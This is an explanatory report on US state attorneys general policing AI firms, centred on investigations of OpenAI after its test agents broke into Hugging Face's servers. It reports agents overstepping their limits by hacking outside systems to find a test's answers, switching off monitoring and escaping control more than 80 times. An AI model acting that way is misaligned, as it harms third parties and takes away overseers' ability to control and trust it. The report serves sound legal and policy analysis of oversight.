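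Some complaints about AI come mainly from one party. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, a Republican, demanded that four AI companies explain why their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump badly on antisemitism. Democratic officials have worried more about AI that discriminates against minorities in hiring or lending. A bipartisan coalition will tend to drop these subjects and concentrate on children. The Hugging Face letter is harder to explain, because AI agents breaking into computers is not an obviously partisan issue. Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) accused OpenAI of putting profits over Americans' safety, and Democrats in California and Delaware acted on the same incident without joining them.

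Attorney general offices also vary widely in size. California's Department of Justice has more than a thousand lawyers, while in a small state two or three people may handle all consumer protection. Few offices employ someone who can read a training log and tell whether a developer's account of a model is complete. Delaware had to hire an investment bank to assess OpenAI's recapitalization. Joint work lets 42 states share one good expert, but it does not help when none of them has the expertise needed.

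States have a reason to let others do the work when the payout is similar either way. Lawyers for four states took Meta to trial, and Minnesota, which was not one of them, will get about as much per resident as California. In the Google case, the lead states got some reward for leading. Oregon received $14.8 million, or about $3.50 per resident, twice the group's average. A coalition that pays every state alike depends on a few large offices willing to work for the rest, or on ambitious attorneys general who want the credit.

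Political ambition can also split a coalition. Many attorneys general run for governor or senator, and a separate settlement can help them politically even if it brings in no more money. Texas announced its own settlement with Meta on the same day as the joint one. Elections also change a coalition's membership. About 30 states voted for an attorney general in November 2026, and some of the winners will inherit an OpenAI investigation when they take office in January. They can withdraw, as can incumbents who change their minds. South Carolina left the states' antitrust suit against Microsoft in 1998, seven months after the suit began. When the federal government settled that case in 2001, half the remaining states accepted the terms, and the other half kept litigating but gained little more.

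Attorneys general may also hesitate to sue a company that is building in their state. OpenAI and its partners, for instance, are building enormous data centers in Texas. Texas still signed the August letter, which fits how most states divide responsibilities. Governors usually court investors, while voters in 43 states elect the attorney general separately. Joining a large group also protects attorneys general, because a company can't easily punish 42 states by building somewhere else.

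The length of joint investigations may be the most serious problem for AI oversight. The joint investigation of Instagram became public in November 2021, and Meta settled in August 2026, four years and nine months later. At that pace, the OpenAI investigation would end in early 2031. Developers now release new models every few months, so by then the states would be arguing about products that nobody had used for years. Promises about how a company tests and monitors its models would still be useful, but promises about a particular chatbot's behavior probably wouldn't.

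### Making national policy by settlement

A settlement with nearly every state works much like a national law, although no legislature has voted for it. In *Federalism on Trial* (2015), Nolette argues that attorneys general have become national policymakers in this way, often by taking a stricter view of a company's duties than federal regulators do. In 2008, for example, the drugmaker Merck agreed with about 30 states to submit its television advertisements to the Food and Drug Administration and wait for the agency's response before running them, which federal law didn't require.

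Meta's settlement is a stronger case. Teenagers now face a default two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and hidden like counts. Zweifel-Keegan's *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens* describes this as a framework that lawmakers had long sought but could not require. An article in Lawfare objects to achieving this through a settlement, which it calls an "end run around the Constitution". In 2025, a federal appeals court had blocked a California law on like counts because there were less restrictive ways to protect minors.

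The usual reply is that Meta agreed to the terms. A company can give up a right in a settlement that the government couldn't have taken away by statute, just as a defendant can waive a trial. The law supports this, but consent means less when the company would otherwise face a $200 billion claim. Still, Meta had strong lawyers and a judge to appeal to, and its chief legal officer praised the terms and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt them.

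That call raises a different worry, that the states may have helped Meta against its competitors. Meta is holding back about $5.3 billion until Google and TikTok adopt similar daily limits, night blocks and age checks and each pay about the same amount. The states therefore have a financial reason to press two companies that were not parties to the case. Calvert lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms of the deal. His longer study, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026), covers both the joint agreement and Texas's.

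One precedent is the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which the largest cigarette makers promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The states then passed laws that made cigarette makers outside the deal put money aside for future claims, which protected the companies inside it from cheaper rivals. Holding competitors to the same rule can be fair. If a rule kept teenagers off Instagram after midnight but didn't cover TikTok, they would just switch apps. The objection to binding competitors is stronger when the states' income depends on doing so.

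In *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012), Duke law professor Margaret Lemos argues that people have less protection when a state sues on their behalf than when they are part of a class action. In a class action for money, a judge must check that the lead plaintiffs represent the others fairly, and members normally get notice and can opt out. Residents get none of these protections when their attorney general sues for them, even though a settlement can sometimes prevent them from recovering the same losses themselves. An attorney general may also prefer a quick settlement and publicity to the best result for those who were harmed.

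Defenders of these suits answer that voters can remove an attorney general, while class members can't remove their lawyers. Legislatures can also narrow the consumer statutes they wrote. But few voters will choose an attorney general because of one settlement, and a Californian who dislikes what Ohio's negotiator accepted can't vote in Ohio. The strongest defense is that each harmed person's claim may be too small or too hard to prove alone, so nobody would sue without the state.

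Lemos's concern applies to Meta's money. Under the agreement, states may spend it on crisis lines, after-school programs and grants to schools, among other things, and in California the legislature and governor will decide how to use much of the state's share. This may do more good than sending each teenager a small check, but it means a child badly harmed by Instagram can get compensation only through her own lawsuit.

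The terms of an OpenAI settlement would matter more than the money. The 42 states could ask for outside audits and release tests, which 42 attorneys general requested in December 2025, and OpenAI would find it easiest to apply them to every user in the country. Anthropic, Google and xAI would not be bound by the deal, so OpenAI would have the same reason as Meta to offer a weaker promise now and a stronger one if its rivals matched it. The states would have to decide whether to accept that offer or investigate the other companies too.

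## What happened when two states pursued OpenAI over the same incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in without help, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

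California and Delaware had obtained safety commitments from OpenAI only nine months earlier. Both states investigated the hack, but Alabama, where OpenAI has users but no other ties, issued a subpoena before either did.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 August | 15 Republican attorneys general | Told OpenAI to keep its records and asked it to stop tests of this kind |
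| 24 August | Alabama | Announced a subpoena under its consumer law |
| Early September | California | Opened a formal investigation |
| September | Members of a US Senate subcommittee | Sent Sam Altman written questions |
| 30 September | California | Served a subpoena |
| 2 November | Delaware | Its subpoena became public |
| 16 November | California | Sued in San Francisco Superior Court |

Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He may therefore have been asking questions informally for weeks before the subpoena he announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

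### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama sent its subpoena to the subsidiary OpenAI OpCo, but defined "OpenAI" broadly enough to include the Foundation and individual board members. About half of the 16 requests in Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) closely follow the list of records that the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states, including Alabama, had told OpenAI to preserve. One of the new requests is for the name of every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of a model test. That list could be very long, because raising such concerns is part of many people's jobs at an AI lab.

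Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The act is an awkward fit because it mainly protects buyers, and OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anyone. Marshall didn't name any Alabamian whom the agents had harmed. He would probably have to rely on what OpenAI told its Alabama customers about safety. If the company refused to cooperate, he would also need to persuade a judge that Alabama can investigate research done in San Francisco.

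The 15 states also asked OpenAI to stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control. The request is understandable, but developers also rely on these tests to learn whether a model is dangerous before releasing it. A long halt might have left OpenAI and the states knowing less about the company's models.

### What California alleges

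California's recent AI law, SB 53, was little help to Bonta. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. Bonta instead sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance. The BBC thought it was the first suit by a state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

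The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. An attorney general can win a fraud claim by showing that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public, without proving that anyone lost money. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight when it was breaking its own internal policies. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

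OpenAI could argue that it was describing its research, not advertising a product. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) makes that defense difficult in California. The California Supreme Court ruled that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, which a state can punish if it is misleading.

OpenAI's best defense to the deception claim may be its own warnings. Bonta says the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and therefore knew the danger. OpenAI can cite the same warnings to show that it disclosed the danger. But customers who read them would not have learned that OpenAI's own test environment was insecure, as Bonta alleges it was.

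The nuisance claim is more ambitious. California courts have been more willing than Oklahoma's to use nuisance law against companies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The case ended in a $305 million settlement. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" seems meant to fit that precedent. But Bonta has to show a continuing danger to the public, and the Hugging Face attack was over within days, whereas lead paint was already on the walls of houses across the state.

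For that he relies on other incidents. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control. Bot Mutiny points out that the Guardian, which also reported the figure, didn't explain what the incidents were. Some may have been trivial, and others may have been nearly as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had separately notified 100 outside organizations by 30 September about activity by its models that got past the organizations' security or may have disrupted their services. The two figures don't conflict, because one incident can affect several organizations and some incidents may affect nobody outside the company.

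OpenAI accepts some of what Bonta describes, but much of the case is unproven:

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI's own account, according to Bonta |
| OpenAI's internal agents could switch off monitoring | OpenAI reported it in October, according to Boone |
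| OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times | Bonta's account of what OpenAI told his office |
| OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs before the attack | Alleged |
| OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public | Alleged |
| OpenAI obstructed Bonta's investigation | Alleged |

Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for removing safeguards from the models it tests. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because testers can't measure how well a model can hack without removing the safeguards that would make it refuse. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI did this without a secure environment or adequate monitoring.

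A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more than a fine, because it would affect all the company's later work. At $2,500 per violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000 if a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations. If the judge counted each of ChatGPT's nine million weekly users in California, the maximum would be $22.5 billion per defendant, which no court is likely to impose. Bonta has a better claim than Florida to an order on testing, because OpenAI runs its research from his state.

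Suing the Foundation puts Bonta in an odd position because he supervises it as a charity, and any penalty it paid would come out of assets he is supposed to protect. Making the PBC give up profits would also reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. But if the Foundation were not a defendant, a judge would have a harder time ordering changes to its Safety and Security Committee.

### OpenAI's response

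OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, has said publicly that the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong. He told Boone that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions.

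His complaint that the suit singles out OpenAI has some force as a policy argument. Every major lab has the problem, he says, and an order against one company would let its rivals carry on as before. The complaint is a poor legal defense, though, since a state can sue one company it thinks broke the law without suing the others. Bonta may yet go further. He said on 30 September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

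OpenAI and Bonta disagree most directly about cooperation. Pusateri says OpenAI has worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and he objected to receiving blog posts and other public material. A letter from the office of Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made a similar complaint. It called OpenAI's reply to his own questions "insufficient" because it didn't include the logs he had asked for. OpenAI had referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and independent assessments by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. This makes Bonta's account more plausible, though a company can lawfully decline a congressman's request, whereas it can't simply ignore a subpoena. Casar also thought the reply revealed significant security errors, so it did contain some substantive information.

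OpenAI has also dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One said they had been the contact for METR and Redwood Research during the reviews of the hack, Duball reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says the employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The 15 states had demanded in August that the company not punish whistleblowers. But California's whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report to a government agency or to someone inside the company with power to act, so they may not cover a report to an outside evaluator. An attorney general could still ask whether the dismissals hindered the evaluators' work, since OpenAI cites their reports in its defense.

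### Where is the charity law?

Bonta may consider California's charity statute and the 2025 memorandum relevant even though the first page of his complaint cites neither. The Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, so a state can use it to allege a charity law violation without listing that law separately. A breach of contract generally isn't enough by itself, so Bonta would normally need a separate claim to enforce the memorandum. He could add one, because California judges readily allow amendments early in a case.

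Bonta's main allegation comes close to describing a breach of the memorandum. He accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and the memorandum requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. But the rule applies to directors' decisions, and employees ran the tests. To prove a breach, Bonta would need evidence that the board, or somebody acting for it, had put profit first on a safety question. That evidence would be in board papers and committee minutes, and he probably doesn't have it if, as he says, OpenAI has given him only public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

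The two older statutes also offer Bonta more than the memorandum, which sets no penalties and whose clearest terms concern notice and appointments rather than how OpenAI runs its tests. A claim for breach might also embarrass him, because it would draw attention to how little the memorandum had done to prevent the hack, though that is only a guess about his motives. The memorandum gives his office quarterly meetings with the PBC's executives, but those meetings evidently didn't get him the records he wanted, since he still needed a subpoena.

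### What Delaware could ask

Jennings issued her subpoena "a year after approving OpenAI's for-profit restructuring", as Baker noted. It is unclear which of her powers she used. If she relied on consumer law, her inquiry will resemble Alabama's. If she relied on her authority over the nonprofit, she can ask how its directors handled the danger, wherever the harm happened.

Jennings could ask the Safety and Security Committee whether anyone told its members that tests would run without the usual safeguards, or that agents had already misbehaved. She could also ask whether they had a say in OpenAI's decision, shortly before the hack, to dissolve its Preparedness team. The committee's power to halt a release didn't help against agents that escaped during testing. Its power to require other safety measures might have helped, if it covers internal tests. That depends on a 2024 board resolution,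 which Jennings could demand to see if she hasn't already.

The committee also has a conflict of interest. OpenAI said in July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The committee is the obvious body to oversee such a review, but unlike Jennings, its members might be reluctant to find that they themselves had missed something.

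If she found that the PBC's board had failed to oversee the tests, she could press the Foundation to use its power to remove the directors. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be judging their own conduct. She could also sue the Foundation's directors for poor oversight, but she would probably have to show bad faith. A committee that asked reasonable questions and got misleading answers would have a good defense.

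California can ask the Foundation many of the same questions. Jennings's main advantage is that her own state's law defines the directors' duties.

### Did the states work together?

In September 2025, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI jointly about deaths linked to ChatGPT. They appear to have acted separately over Hugging Face. They issued their subpoenas weeks apart, and only California has sued. There is no public sign that they have agreed to share evidence or divide the work, though they could have done so privately. A separate investigation by 42 states into ChatGPT's effects on users was already under way before the hack.

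The states may be sharing material more widely. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer who advises companies in state investigations, predicted in August that Alabama would probably share OpenAI's responses with other states, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*. The Republican states saved themselves work by agreeing on one list of records in their August letter. Separate subpoenas may also burden OpenAI less than they appear to, because it can give much of the same material to each state. The main extra burden is negotiating with each state over what OpenAI may withhold.

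Federal officials have done less than the states to bind OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* describes letters to Altman from members of a homeland security subcommittee. According to Duball, reports emerged on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, was probably stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. OpenAI and its competitors had just reached a nonbinding agreement with the White House on stronger internal oversight and outside audits.

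### What the overlap changed

OpenAI made its biggest known change before any state had subpoenaed it over the hack. In the week before Alabama's subpoena, it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The 15 states had already threatened action by then, but the company also had to worry about its customers, its coming stock-market listing and the embarrassment of the hack, so it's impossible to tell how much the states contributed to the decision.

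The states deserve more credit for bringing out information. According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office about more than 80 losses of control, and his lawsuit made the number public. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers will be able to question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to punish the company for withholding documents. Some of that evidence will probably become public, and Delaware could then use it without an agreement with California. OpenAI also has to give every state the same account, because a contradiction could be used as evidence against it.

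Bonta's lawsuit may make OpenAI less candid. He sued 47 days after serving his subpoena, and he used OpenAI's admission to his office and its published research against it. Its lawyers may now advise it to tell Delaware as little as the law allows, and other developers may decide to publish less about their own failures. Bonta could reasonably answer that he sued partly because OpenAI was already withholding information, but a judge has not yet decided whether it was.

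California's suit takes some of the pressure off Delaware to act quickly. Jennings can wait to see what the evidence shows about the board before deciding whether to sue. She also keeps her leverage if OpenAI settles with Bonta, because he can't give up Delaware's claims. If a California settlement changed how OpenAI tests its models but left the board as it is, Jennings could still press for a nonprofit board with more members who don't also sit on the PBC's board.
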